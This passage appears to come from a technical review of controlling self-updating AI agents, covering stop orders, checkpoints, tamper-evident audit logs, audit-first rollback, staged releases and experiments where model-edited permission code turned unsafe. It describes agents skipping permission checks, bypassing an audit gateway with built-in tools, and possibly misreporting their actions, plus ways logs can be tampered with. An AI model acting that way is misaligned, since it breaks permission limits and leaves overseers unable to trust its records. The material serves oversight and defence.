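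The damage from a stop order can also last after the order ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", but the government issued another with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and deepwater permits fell by about 71%, according to one legal analysis that Perez cites.

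The more people depend on an AI system, the stronger the evidence needed to justify stopping it. Suppose a stop causes 1 unit of harm whether or not the danger is real, and failing to stop a real danger causes 20. Stopping is worthwhile if the danger is more than 5% likely to be real. If hospitals and banks have backups that reduce the harm from a stop to 0.2, the threshold falls to 1%. Good backups therefore let the authorities act earlier, on weaker evidence. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to maintain a minimum service during an AI outage.

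These objections are strongest against powers with no clear limits. Removing stop powers altogether would leave the decision to companies that lose money by stopping. Perez instead proposes emergency orders that:

- identify the activity to stop and limit disruption to other users
- give reasons
- expire after a short period unless the authority shows that they are still necessary
- state the conditions for resuming service and who may certify that the system meets them

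Affected companies could also ask for a prompt review. The Kill Switch bill offers review and responses short of a full shutdown, but it would be safer if each stop order had an expiry date and conditions for resuming operation.

Companies can settle most of this without waiting for a law. Perez argues that a plan agreed before the system goes live should bind every party needed for a stop. The retailer could write one into its contracts with the model provider and the cloud host. The plan would name the people who may order a stop, the evidence they need, the order in which each company acts, the records each must preserve and the person who approves a restart. It should also let the companies verify a stop order, since otherwise an impostor could use the plan to shut down the retailer's ordering.

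## Saving states to return to and keeping the audit trail

Operators cannot roll a system back without an earlier state to restore. They need to start saving checkpoints and keeping the audit trail before the system commits its first update, because they cannot reliably reconstruct either later.

Few designs include this preparation. The survey *Always-On Agents* sorted 435 works by which of ten operations on stored state they cover. Retrieving state appears in 269 works and writing it in 200, but forgetting appears in only 66 and rollback in 27, which makes rollback the rarest. The 27 works cover three different kinds of rollback:

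- internal-state rollback, which reverts a stored fact or a merger of several memories
- workflow rollback, which compensates for the completed steps of an unfinished task
- external-effect rollback, which undoes an external effect such as a payment

The survey does not count these kinds separately but describes external-effect rollback as the rarest. The total number of works covering rollback is also uncertain, because two people who coded a sample of 236 works agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as covering it. Even if the true total were twice the reported figure, only about one work in eight would cover rollback.

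### What a checkpoint must contain

Lonkar's recovery package is a good starting list of what to save. Besides the memory formats, tool versions, settings and conversion steps already described, it includes the agent's earlier configuration: the model, prompts, memory, tools, the code connecting them, and the rules the agent must obey. A self-updating system also needs a saved copy of its evaluator and its update procedure if updates can change them. Lonkar has not tried the package on a real agent.

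The table shows what could go wrong if the operators of the coding agent tried to restore Monday's version with one item missing.

| Missing item | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Weights and adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model) | Monday's prompts and skills run on Thursday's weights, a combination that nobody has tested |
| Prompts and standing instructions | The agent still follows an instruction it added on Tuesday |
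| Memory and its format | The agent loses its notes, or cannot read them because an update converted them |
| Skills | The workaround stays in the library |
| Tool and service versions | Monday's skills call a tool with options that the newer tool rejects |
| Record of permissions | Investigators cannot tell what the agent had permission to do on Monday |
| Feature and routing settings | Requests keep going to Thursday's copy |
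| Evaluator | A weakened test admits the workaround again |
| Update procedure | The restored agent still changes itself by Thursday's rules |
| Conversion steps | The old version cannot load data written since Monday |

If another company hosts the model, the operators usually cannot save its weights. They can record the exact model version, but they cannot return to it if the provider withdraws it.

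All the items in a checkpoint must come from the same moment. If operators copy the memory at noon and the skills at 12:05, and the system commits an update to both in between, the checkpoint combines old memory with new skills, a state the system was never in. Pausing updates during the copy prevents this. Operators should also save a manifest, which lists every item with its hash. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The manifest's own hash can then identify the whole version. Manifests also save space, because several checkpoints can refer to one copy of an unchanged file.

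Existing checkpoint software may cover only part of the list. The agent frameworks in *Safe to Resume?* leave out the agent's working files. General tools can save a running program, but according to *AgentRewind* (2026) they do not provide a recovery process for the agent as a whole. AgentRewind restores the agent's context and environment together and gives the restored agent information from its previous attempts.

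### What a rollback must not rewind

Some records, including the audit trail and the current list of permissions, must stay outside the state that a rollback replaces. The checkpoint should record which permissions the agent had at the time, but the restored agent should get its permissions from the current list.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a design for running self-evolving agents in which restoring a checkpoint leaves the records of human decisions, model calls and external effects in place. When the system starts a separate copy from a checkpoint, it checks the saved permissions again and removes any that have expired or been revoked.

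The number of times an agent has used an approval must also stay outside the checkpoint. Suppose a manager approves one refund, the agent pays it, and operators then restore a checkpoint from before the payment. If the count is part of the checkpoint, the approval looks unused and the agent can pay again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore recommends keeping approvals and their counts in a store that the agent cannot modify.

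### How many checkpoints to keep

Suppose a system commits an update every six hours, and operators save a checkpoint just before each one. If they may find a fault up to 30 days after the update that caused it, they need at least

30 days × 4 checkpoints a day = 120 checkpoints

With Composer's five-hour cycle, the figure would be 144. If the system keeps updating after somebody finds the fault, each day of delay before the rollback adds four more checkpoints on the six-hour schedule.

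The storage needed depends on how much of the model each update changes. A model with 7.6 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 120 full copies need about 1.8 terabytes. If updates change only a 100-megabyte adapter, one copy of the model and 120 adapters need about 27 gigabytes. Operators could save one checkpoint a day instead of one per update, which cuts the number to about 30, but a rollback might then discard up to three good updates along with the bad one.

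The 30-day limit is a guess. A harmful skill can sit unused for months, and if somebody finds it 40 days after the system acquired it, all 120 checkpoints may contain it. Operators should therefore keep a few known-good states for much longer, perhaps one a month.

Lonkar's update gate provides another reason to keep old versions. It compares each candidate's protected capabilities with a fixed reference version, so that small losses cannot build up unnoticed. If the team replaces the reference, it must test the new one against the old one, and the permitted losses add up:

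largest permitted loss = ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ

Here ε is the loss permitted between the current reference and the running version, and each ρ is the loss permitted at one replacement of the reference. If every allowance is two percentage points, the running version could be up to 12 points worse than the original after five replacements. A team that has kept the original can measure the actual loss.

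### What each log entry needs

Suppose a customer complains that the coding agent deleted her records on Wednesday. An investigator has to trace the deletion to the skill that caused it, and then to the update that admitted the skill. The relevant log entries might look like this:

| Entry | Event | Version running | Caused by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310, Monday | Operators save a checkpoint | 41 | Scheduled save |
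| 355, Tuesday | The agent skips a permission check during a repair | 41 | A bug report |
| 356, Tuesday | The gate admits the workaround as a skill because of its task score | 41, then 42 | Entry 355 |
| 402, Wednesday | The agent deletes the records using that skill | 42 | Entry 356 |

Without the last column, the investigator would have to guess from the times which of Tuesday's events mattered.

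Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each action:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the information the agent used, and where it came from
- hashes of the agent, tools and skills loaded at the time
- the agent that delegated the task, if any

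The hashes are essential for a self-updating system because a skill's contents can change while its name stays the same. The log leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because the form of that reasoning varies between providers.

The audit trail entry for an update should include the hashes of the old and new versions, the version of the gate, the test results and the name of anyone who approved it. If the update merged several items, the entry should list them all. For trial releases, Lonkar adds the start and end times, the amount of live work involved, any alerts and the reason for any rollback. *EvoTrainer* (2026), a system that revises its own training code, stores the ancestry of its models, the changes to its code and the decisions to keep, discard or merge them. But it stores these records in its own working memory, so operators would need a protected copy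 to use as an audit trail.

Links between entries make faults much easier to trace in tests. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* planted faults in 120 agent runs and tried to trace each one to the exact step where it began. Full records identified the step in 98.3% of runs, records without the links showing where information came from in 48.3%, and a log of tool calls alone in 16.7%. These figures are probably higher than operators would see in practice, because the records had been designed to capture the kinds of faults that were planted.

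The program that runs the agent should write the audit trail entries, since the model may misreport what it read or did. The program itself must also label the source of each piece of information. In a study the paper cites, one planted line of text caused a simple source check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

Detailed records need not take up much space. In a separate test, the recording software ran 20,000 times and its records averaged 524 bytes each, not counting the full text, which was stored separately. Agents that work from screenshots need far more space, because the original screenshots may be impossible to recover later.

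### Protecting the log

Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. Hash chaining makes tampering detectable if somebody gets around this restriction. Each entry's hash covers both its own contents and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If somebody edits entry 356, its hash changes and no longer matches the one that entry 357 used.

Each entry in the chain reveals changes to the one before it, so the chain alone can't reveal a change to the last entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the chain revealed the tampering at every position except the last. Storing a separate fingerprint for each completed batch of 100 entries made tampering with the last entry detectable too.

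Checking a chain also cannot show whether someone has deleted its most recent entries because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the first 300 entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain. And anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite an entry and recalculate every later hash. To detect either kind of tampering, operators need to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere the tamperer cannot reach.

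The system should not have write access to the storage that holds its log. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the log and the permission rules on a separate computer for which the agent has no password or key. The agent's requests pass through a gateway on that computer, which records each decision as a new log entry that the agent cannot alter.

For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. If two companies may later dispute what happened, they suggest regularly publishing a hash of the log on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries. This would expose a company that showed different histories to different people. Public logs of website security certificates work on a similar principle. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs only three kilobytes of proof.

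None of these measures can detect an action that was never recorded. When Kodathala tested two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools, the model used those tools and bypassed the gateway. Operators therefore have to disable any tool that lets the agent act without creating an entry in the audit trail.

### Rebuilding state from the log

In most systems, the log describes changes that happen somewhere else. Event sourcing makes the log the primary record and calculates the state from it. If eₙ is the nth event, then

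Sₙ = apply(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

To recover Monday's state, operators start from the beginning and apply every event up to entry 310.

*The Log is the Agent* uses this method in a system called ActiveGraph. Each event has an identifier, a type, its contents, the person or component that produced it, the event that caused it and a timestamp. The agent's rules are part of the state, so the agent can change them only by adding an event to the log.

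Replaying the log would not normally reproduce an agent's behaviour, because a language model may answer the same request differently each time. ActiveGraph solves this by saving every response from a model or tool under a hash of the request. During a replay, it looks up the saved response instead of making a new call. In a strict replay, it also compares the new events with the old ones and reports the first difference.

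Operators can also copy the log up to a chosen event and continue differently from there. For example, they could branch just before entry 356, leave out the workaround and see how the agent handles Wednesday's tasks. They would pay only for model calls made after the branch.

The paper demonstrates replay on an agent that researches companies and does not test a self-improving agent.

Event sourcing does not yet replace checkpoints. ActiveGraph has to replay a million-event log in full, and changes to the format of events make old logs harder to use. Replaying a payment event restores the record of the payment but does not reverse it. Operators would also still have to save any changed model weights, since repeating the training would be expensive and might produce different ones. A practical system could restore the nearest checkpoint and replay the events after it.

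### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

An audit trail is supposed to be permanent, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data deleted in many circumstances. The survey *Always-On Agents* found no work that resolves this conflict. Users also may not know which data to ask to have deleted. The survey cites an audit of 2,050 stored memories, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorisation.

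One partial solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. The log holds only a hash of each message, and the encrypted message is stored separately. Kodathala's system deletes the encrypted contents on request but leaves the log entry in place, so the chain remains valid. An auditor can still see that an event took place but can no longer read its contents.

Bindschaedler and colleagues delete data by destroying its encryption key. Their design derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recreate an entry's key after it is destroyed. Destroying the batch key makes every entry in the batch unreadable, so operators must first re-encrypt any they want to keep. Giving each user's entries a separate random key would avoid this problem.

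A hash can also reveal personal data. Someone who suspects that it represents a ten-digit phone number can hash all ten billion possibilities and look for a match. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends keyed hashes for sensitive identifiers. Nobody can test guesses against a keyed hash without the secret key.

If a system calculates its state from the log, deleting the contents of an event may make later states impossible to rebuild. The paper also advises keeping any conversation that contributed to a stored memory for as long as the memory exists. If a user asks for that conversation to be deleted, operators may have to delete the memory too.

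A user's data may be in all 120 checkpoints, so restoring one could bring back a record the user asked the company to delete. Operators can keep a list of deletion requests outside the checkpoints and apply it to any restored state before running that state. The list should identify records by random numbers so that it does not preserve the data. Letting ordinary checkpoints expire after 30 days limits how long deleted data stays in them, and operators can remove users' memories from the few states they keep longer.

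Weights are harder because nobody can delete a fact from them as they would delete a row from a database. If a model has learned someone's personal data, operators may have to discard every checkpoint trained on it, and they can then no longer roll back to those checkpoints. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps the data, and whether the remaining details could still identify someone.

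## Rolling back so that the record matches what is running

An operator can check the audit trail or the live state to find out which version of a system is running. The two may differ after a failed update, because switching to a new version and recording the outcome are separate operations. If the software crashes between them, the audit trail can show one version while another is running.

Suppose the coding agent is on version 41 and its operators try version 42 on live tasks for an hour, a test engineers call a canary release. During that hour, version 42 is running but the audit trail has no entry showing that it passed. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics* (Qin et al.) calls this a provisional state and describes two ways it can end badly, using examples from software that updates the skills of a robot arm.

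In one case, the trial of a new version stops with an error. The update software measures the new version's success rate from records of recent tasks, but an unrelated part of the system starts writing timestamps without a time zone, and the software cannot compare the times. It marks the update as failed but never switches back to the old version. An operator who reads the audit trail therefore concludes that the old version is running, although the live state shows the new one.

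In the other case, the rollback fails. The software calls the routine that should restore the old version, but the routine stops with an error because another update has changed the list of active versions. If the software still logs the rollback as completed, the entry is false and nobody has a reason to check it.

### Restoring first and recording afterwards

Qin and colleagues propose this procedure:

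1. Before switching, the update software saves the earlier state and prepares a routine that will restore it.
2. It sets a deadline for the trial, so that a stalled trial cannot leave the new version live indefinitely.
3. It switches to the new version and starts the trial.
4. If the trial succeeds, the software records PROMOTED. If anything goes wrong or the deadline passes, it runs the restore routine before it writes a final record.
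5. If the restore routine finishes without an error, the software records ROLLED_BACK. If the routine fails, the software records FAILED along with both errors, and a person must find out what is running and reconcile it with the record.

The software also blocks a second update to the same skill until it has written the final record for the first. This prevents many of the conflicts that could make a rollback fail.

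In the last two steps, the software restores version 41 and then records ROLLED_BACK. If it crashes between them, the entry is missing, which an operator can notice. In the reverse order, a crash would leave a false entry.

Qin and colleagues call the procedure "audit-first" because the audit trail takes priority over the live state, although the software writes the record last. If the audit trail and the live state disagree, the software changes the live state to match the last version that the trail shows as accepted. It does this even if the new version passed its trial but the software could not record the success.

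The procedure counts a restore as successful if the routine reports no error. But the routine might finish normally and leave a second server on version 42, so the software should also check what is running before it records ROLLED_BACK. If version 42 can commit updates to itself during its trial, the prepared routine may not undo them, so operators should switch updates off until the trial ends.

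The audit trail should also show when a trial started. Otherwise, investigators could attribute something version 42 did during the trial to version 41. *ICAN-Deploy* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that records the start. It gives each robot an identity hash computed partly from the names of its skills but not their version numbers, so that operators don't have to recertify the robot after every update. Two versions of a grasping skill that use very different amounts of force therefore leave the robot with the same hash, so each entry in the audit trail needs to include the version as well.

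*Audit-First Rollback Semantics* argues informally that every trial ends, that the final record matches the live state unless it is FAILED, and that any error the software catches leads to a truthful record. Qin and colleagues did not use a computer to check that the program follows the specification. *ICAN-Deploy* reports a computer check of all 38 states of a small model of a similar pipeline. The check confirmed that the trial setting never outlasts the trial, but it didn't test whether the audit trail matches the live state.

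### The fault tests

Qin and colleagues tested the procedure by deliberately causing errors at twelve points in the update software. They compared it with a variant of the same software that skips the restore step and keeps the new version running, a policy they call fail-open. They ran 50 trials of each design at each point, for a total of 1,200.

| Where the error occurred | Audit-first | Fail-open |
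|---|---|---|
| Measuring the trial's results (4 points) | ROLLED_BACK, old version live; 200 of 200 agree | FAILED, new version live; 0 of 200 agree |
| Restoring the old version (4 points) | FAILED, new version live; 200 of 200 agree | FAILED, new version live; 200 of 200 agree |
| Writing the record (4 points) | ROLLED_BACK, old version live; 200 of 200 agree | FAILED, new version live; 0 of 200 agree |
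| All | 600 of 600 | 200 of 600 |

Agreement does not always mean that the rollback worked. In a third of the audit-first trials, the record ended as FAILED and the new version was still live. Qin and colleagues counted these trials as agreement because FAILED is the signal for a person to check. The fail-open design ended this way in all 600 of its trials, but they counted it as agreement only where the audit-first design would have ended the same way. The figure of 200 therefore reflects the scoring more than any difference in how the fail-open design behaved.

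Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros follow from the definition of fail-open. The tests do show that the audit-first program behaved as specified at all twelve points. Repeating each test 50 times adds little, because the planted error sends the program down the same path every time. The reported confidence interval, which puts agreement at 99.4% or higher, therefore doesn't predict how the program would handle errors nobody planned for.

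The tests also leave out the option of keeping version 42 running and recording that, which would make the record match the live state without a rollback. The argument for restoring version 41 therefore has to rest on the danger of running a version that hasn't finished its trial.

Recovery was fast, with a median of 63 milliseconds from the update request to the final record, and 95% of audit-first trials finished within 335 milliseconds. The fail-open design was only slightly faster, at 60 and 325 milliseconds. However, Qin and colleagues had shortened the trial period from 30 seconds to 0.3, and restoring the old version meant changing one entry in a table. Restoring a coding agent's memory, skills and data formats would take longer.

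The *ICAN-Deploy* tests gave a similar result on a simulated robot arm. When the testers crashed the measuring software partway through a trial, the pipeline restored the old version in all 50 runs. Without the code that catches the error, the new version stayed active in all 50.

### Crashes that the procedure does not cover

The restore routine is part of the update software, so it cannot run if the operating system kills that software or the host loses power. Qin and colleagues did not test either case. After such a crash, the audit trail may still show a trial in progress, and a person has to inspect the live state, correct it and try again. Qin and colleagues suggest adding an on-disk journal that records each switch before it happens, which the software could use to recover after a restart.

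A journal of version switches does not establish what happened outside the system. *L3M* (2026) describes software that runs self-improving agents and lets only one process write to each agent's log. But acting and recording the result are still separate operations, so if the system crashes between them, the log may not show whether a payment went through. Operators then have to check with the payment provider or repeat the request in a way that cannot charge the customer twice.

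If a system runs on several servers, they should all end up on the same version. Qin and colleagues outline a protocol in which each server runs its own trial and reports to a coordinator. If every server reports success, they all keep the new version, and if any server fails or doesn't reply in time, the others roll back. Nobody has built this protocol yet. It also appears to conflict with the deadline rule, because if the coordinator crashes after the servers report, the servers keep the new version live until the coordinator restarts.

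Some agents cannot run two versions side by side. *MOSS* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own source code and exists as a single copy, tied to its user's sessions, memory and credentials. The system tests a new version in isolation and then swaps it in. If it has to roll back, it uses a separate record of the last version known to work rather than the swap request, because an outdated request could trap it in a loop of rollbacks. The user's memory stays in place during a swap, so restoring the old program does not by itself remove anything the new one wrote there.

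### Releasing an update in stages

Fewer updates need a rollback if operators expose them to live work gradually. *Governed Capability Evolution*, by Qin and colleagues, sets out seven stages for a new version of a robot's skill:

1. Registration: the system stores the new version but does not let the robot use it.
2. Compatibility checks: the system checks that the robot can call the new version, that existing safety policies cover it, that its behaviour has not become erratic, and that rollback would still work.
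3. Sandbox: the new version attempts standard tasks in isolation, with added noise, delays and tool failures.
4. Shadow deployment: the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one, but only the old one controls the robot.
5. Activation: the new version takes over, perhaps only in some settings or with a person's approval.
6. Monitoring: the system watches for a decline in performance or safety.
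7. Rollback and audit: the system restores the old version if necessary and records the whole history.

Qin and colleagues compared this process with making no upgrades and with activating every new version immediately. They ran six rounds of upgrades on a simulated robot arm, 15 times for each approach. The table shows averages for the final round.

| | No upgrades | Immediate activation | Staged release |
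|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Task attempts that broke or nearly broke a policy | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

Staged release has a clear safety benefit, but by Qin and colleagues' figures it raised task success by only 1.9 percentage points, about a quarter of the 7.4-point gain from immediate activation. This does not fit their claim that staged release keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. Results varied so much between runs that the true difference in task success could be considerably larger or smaller.

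In a separate test, the early checks accepted all 18 sound versions and blocked 18 of 24 faulty ones, leaving six borderline cases for later stages. Loosening the thresholds by 10% halved the share of faulty versions blocked, and tightening them by 10% raised it to 100%. Shadow deployment caught 40% of the problems found before activation, including every case in which the new version kept retrying erratically.

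These results probably make the process look more reliable than it is, because Qin and colleagues designed the faults to fail particular checks. They also acknowledge that a simulator can reset a robot arm instantly, while a real arm has to return to a safe position and may be touching something at the time.

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes staged release in a commercial system. The agent's long-term knowledge changes only through numbered versions of items such as prompts and search settings. Each new version must pass offline tests and a gradual release, and the system can return to the previous one if live safeguards fail. The developers first tried new methods in new workflows with little traffic. Because the agent keeps no hidden memory between sessions, the version numbers identify most of what could change its behaviour.

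### What should trigger a rollback

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, the monitor can let the new version continue, restrict what it can do, refer the decision to a person, or roll back. The monitor tracks the success rate, policy warnings, unusual behaviour and how often the system or a person has to intervene. Qin and colleagues fixed the thresholds before the main experiments.

A trigger based on performance alone can miss harmful updates. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested a rule that rolled back whenever performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. Three faulty versions were introduced in each of four runs. The rule caught all three in three runs but none in the fourth, where no drop exceeded 15%. It caused no false rollbacks. The rule would also miss a steady decline of 5% a round, because its baseline would fall along with performance.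 Comparison with a fixed reference version, like the one in Lonkar's update gate, would reveal the decline.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, use several rollback triggers for prediction models that retrain as their data changes. Their system gives a new model 20% of the work and then all of it. It rolls back if the new model is less accurate than the old one by a set margin, if the incoming data looks corrupted, or if the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer. The last trigger covers cases where the new model beats the old one but both are bad. If the correct answers needed to score the model don't arrive in time, the system rolls back and alerts an operator.

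Their system also pauses retraining after a rollback, because retraining might produce the same faulty model again. If corrupted data caused the rollback, retraining stays off until the data has been clean for a while or a long time limit expires. If poor accuracy caused it, the pause is shorter and can end early in an emergency. Similarly, a self-updating agent's updates could stay off until operators have dealt with the cause.

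### Removing a version or demoting it

Once operators decide to take a faulty version out of use, *Governed Capability Evolution* offers three options. A hard rollback removes the version from active use immediately. A soft demotion also removes it from active use but returns it to the sandbox or shadow stage for study. A profile demotion restricts it to lower-risk settings, such as simulation.

A hard rollback makes sense when operators understand the fault or when running the version is dangerous even in a test. Soft demotion is more useful when the cause is unclear, because engineers can reproduce the fault and write a check for it. But a demoted version of a self-updating agent needs its own copy of the memory and skill library, because it could still change the live system by writing to shared ones. Profile demotion suits a version that works well in one setting and badly in another,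 though operators must then record which of the two versions in use runs where.

### Restoring at once or keeping the service running

Cloud services often keep a partly installed update running after an error, because an outage usually does more harm than running the new version for a while. Qin and colleagues argue that a robot should not keep such an update running, since a half-installed grasping skill could move the arm dangerously while the operator decides what to do.

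As with a stop order, the better choice depends on the likelihood of harm and the cost of a mistake. Let q be the probability that the new version is harmful, H the harm it would do before a person could decide, and C the cost of restoring the old version unnecessarily. Restoring immediately is better when

q × H > (1 − q) × C

Suppose the trial crashes because of the timestamp fault. The crash is weak evidence about the new version, so q might still be about 5%. If C is 1 and H is 2, as they might be for a website, keeping the new version is better, because 0.1 is less than 0.95. If H is instead 100, as it might be for a robot, the left side is 5 and restoring is better.

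Unnecessary rollbacks can hurt performance. Sadeghian and colleagues took a simple policy that retrained a model whenever the data seemed to change and added a staged trial with rollback. They tested it on 13 data streams on subjects such as electricity, weather and airlines. When they penalised each retraining only as much as one wrong prediction, the trial made overall results worse on 11 of the 13 streams and better on one. It rejected many new models that would have been improvements, with up to 57 rollbacks in one run.

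Rollback did not help much with corrupted data either. On a stream with subtle corruption, Sadeghian and colleagues' full system rolled back about nine times per run but scored about 8% lower than the simple policy without rollback. Rollback was not the only reason for the lower score, since the full system also trained its models on fewer examples.

These experiments weight every wrong prediction equally, so they are a poor guide to systems in which one error can injure someone or delete a customer's records. They are more relevant to services where errors are frequent and minor. If version 42 of a coding agent makes an error, operators could withdraw its permission to delete files or make payments, and let it continue with harmless tasks while somebody investigates. Restoring version 41 immediately is cautious only if version 41 is still safe to run.

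## Choosing which version runs after a failure

A known-good state can become unsafe without anyone changing it. If version 41 passed its checks in March and a service it depends on changed its permission rules in April, the March result no longer shows that version 41 is safe. New tests may reveal the problem, but choosing which version to run next is a separate decision. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* describes a series of experiments on that decision.

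### How a tested program becomes unsafe

The main example is an agent that needs permission for every protected action. The original program asks the permission service each time. An optimised version asks once, stores the answer, and from then on checks only whether the version number of the user's access token has changed. In the experiments, a permission check costs 12 units, a version query costs 1 and the action costs 1. For ten requests, the totals would be:

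Original: 10 × (12 + 1) = 130

Optimised: (12 + 1 + 1) + 9 × (1 + 1) = 32

The shortcut is safe as long as every revocation changes the token's version number. Suppose the service then introduces delegated permission, which makes a token valid only while the grant it derives from is valid. If a manager withdraws that grant after the fifth request, the token's version number stays the same, so the optimised program carries out the last five actions without permission. The original program rejects them because it checks with the service whether the token is still valid.

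In what security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use error, a condition changes after a system checks it but before the system acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining the check and the action in a single tool call, which removes the gap between them. A stored test result can go out of date in the same way, since operators may restore a checkpoint months after testing it.

In one study, three language models repeatedly edited small permission-checking programs over 72 runs. In each round, the model wrote two new versions and a fixed rule chose which version to run. The test environment kept its own record of protected actions, so a program could not pass by hiding an action or by refusing every request. After four rounds, the task changed to include either delegated permission or a new classification of resources, along with tests for the change. No earlier test had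 covered either one.

The change made 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised unsafe, although they had passed full testing at the start. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to miss permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. The original program remained correct in all 72 runs.

Rolling back to the latest version with a full pass on record would often have failed. That version was unsafe in 20 of the 72 runs, made other errors in 15 and was fully correct in 37. The researchers chose changes that could break stored permissions, so these figures do not show how often a version that once passed stops working correctly in practice.

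### Old scores can keep an unsafe program running

Many self-improving systems archive their versions with test scores and use the scores to decide which version to run. A second experiment used two such systems, the search program OpenEvolve and the archive functions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in 48 runs. The permission rules changed after round 8.

When the software chose by the old scores, 22 of the 48 runs kept the same unsafe program until round 100. All 22 were among the 24 runs that used GPT. Each of their archives contained a correct program.

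In one of these runs, the version from round 3 scored about 0.108 on the old tests and zero on the new ones. Correct versions from rounds 9 and 13 were already in the archive, but the old scores kept the round 3 version in first place. When the researchers rescored a copy of the archive at round 20, the software switched to the round 13 version before the model had written any new code.

The table compares the two approaches after 60 rounds. The main tests include the new permission rules. The independent tests combine events in ways the main tests do not, and the researchers did not use them in the selection.

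| | Unsafe on main tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Rescored archive | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

Like any update gate, rescoring removes only the faults that the tests can detect. One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but a single version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the outdated decision for request B look current.

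New faults can also appear later. Of the 48 runs that continued to round 100 and always used the current main tests to choose a version, 8 at some point ran a version that was unsafe on the independent tests. One run was correct at round 20, unsafe at 63, correct at 68 and unsafe again at 93, with a different program each time.

The problem also occurs with models other than GPT. On a task built around Casbin, a real permission engine, choosing a version by its old scores left 12 of 24 runs unsafe, and the programs that failed were Sonnet's. Choosing by current tests left none unsafe.

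It also matters which version the operators retest. In the 72-run experiment, retesting only the version that the model would edit next did not change what ran, and unsafe programs were live in 132 of 432 rounds, the same as with no retesting. Retesting the version about to run reduced the number of unsafe rounds to zero on the main tests.

Old scores can remain useful if the rules have not changed. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-ran 1,929 evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and found that the decisions based on them stayed the same.

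### When no version passes

An unsafe program can also stay live when every score is up to date. Let wₙ₋₁ be the live program, and u₁ and u₂ the two new versions. The system first finds the set A of programs that pass the current tests:

A = {w ∈ {wₙ₋₁, u₁, u₂} : Pass(w) = 1}

It then chooses the next live program, wₙ:

wₙ = the best program in A, if A is not empty
wₙ = wₙ₋₁, if A is empty

The last line, called the keep rule, applies only when the live program has just failed its tests. The live program is one of the three candidates, so A is empty only if the live program has failed too. The rule can look harmless because a failed update should normally leave the old version in place.

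The researchers compared the keep rule with a rule that restores the original program, applying both to the same 42 unsafe programs, proposed repairs and test results. Both repairs failed in six cases when GPT wrote them and in eight when Sonnet did. In all 14 cases, the keep rule left the unsafe program running, while the restore rule ended the unsafe behaviour.

Under the keep rule, a detected fault can last a long time. In 198 longer runs, which used full tests from round 4, unsafe programs were live in 346 of the later rounds. In each of those rounds, the tests had rejected all three candidates, so the system kept running the same code. Qwen wrote the unsafe programs in 345 of those rounds, so a better editing model can make the problem much rarer.

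An assessor who checks only the final version may also miss earlier failures. All 66 of Sonnet's runs ended with a correct program, but in 39 an unsafe version went live at some point, nearly always before the full tests began. The assessor therefore needs test results for every version that went live.

### Restoring the first version, restoring an earlier version or pausing

There are three main alternatives to the keep rule.

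| Rule | What runs when no candidate passes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the first version | The original program | The original may no longer be safe |
| Validated rollback | An earlier version that passes today's checks, or nothing if none does | The checks may miss a fault |
| Pause | Nothing, until a version passes | People may need the service in the meantime |

Restoring the first version worked in most of the experiments because the original program asked for permission every time and stayed correct. In 24 runs, the researchers added a requirement for a receipt that no existing program met, so restoring any old version without checking it would have been a mistake. The editing model produced a correct repair in the first round in 23 of these runs and in the second round in the other. Pausing therefore prevented only one round of unsafe operation across all 24 runs, though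 it would matter more if repairs took longer.

Validated rollback is the best general choice of the three. It can keep more of the useful updates than returning to the first version, and it pauses the system if no saved version passes its tests. In the experiments, these tests were separate from those that guided the editing, so a version was less likely to pass only because earlier updates had adapted to the tests.

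Finding a version that passes the current checks could take ten hours if operators have 120 checkpoints and test them one at a time, at five minutes each. Operators can avoid most of this delay by retesting a few known-good states whenever the rules change, so that one is ready before anything fails. If a pause would itself be dangerous, they also need a reduced service that has passed the current checks.

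Operators can also put a guard outside the program to block unauthorised actions as they happen. In 288 runs, such a guard prevented every unauthorised action, but 35 of the final programs failed to do all their required work. A guard can limit the harm while operators look for a version that works.

### Which version to edit next

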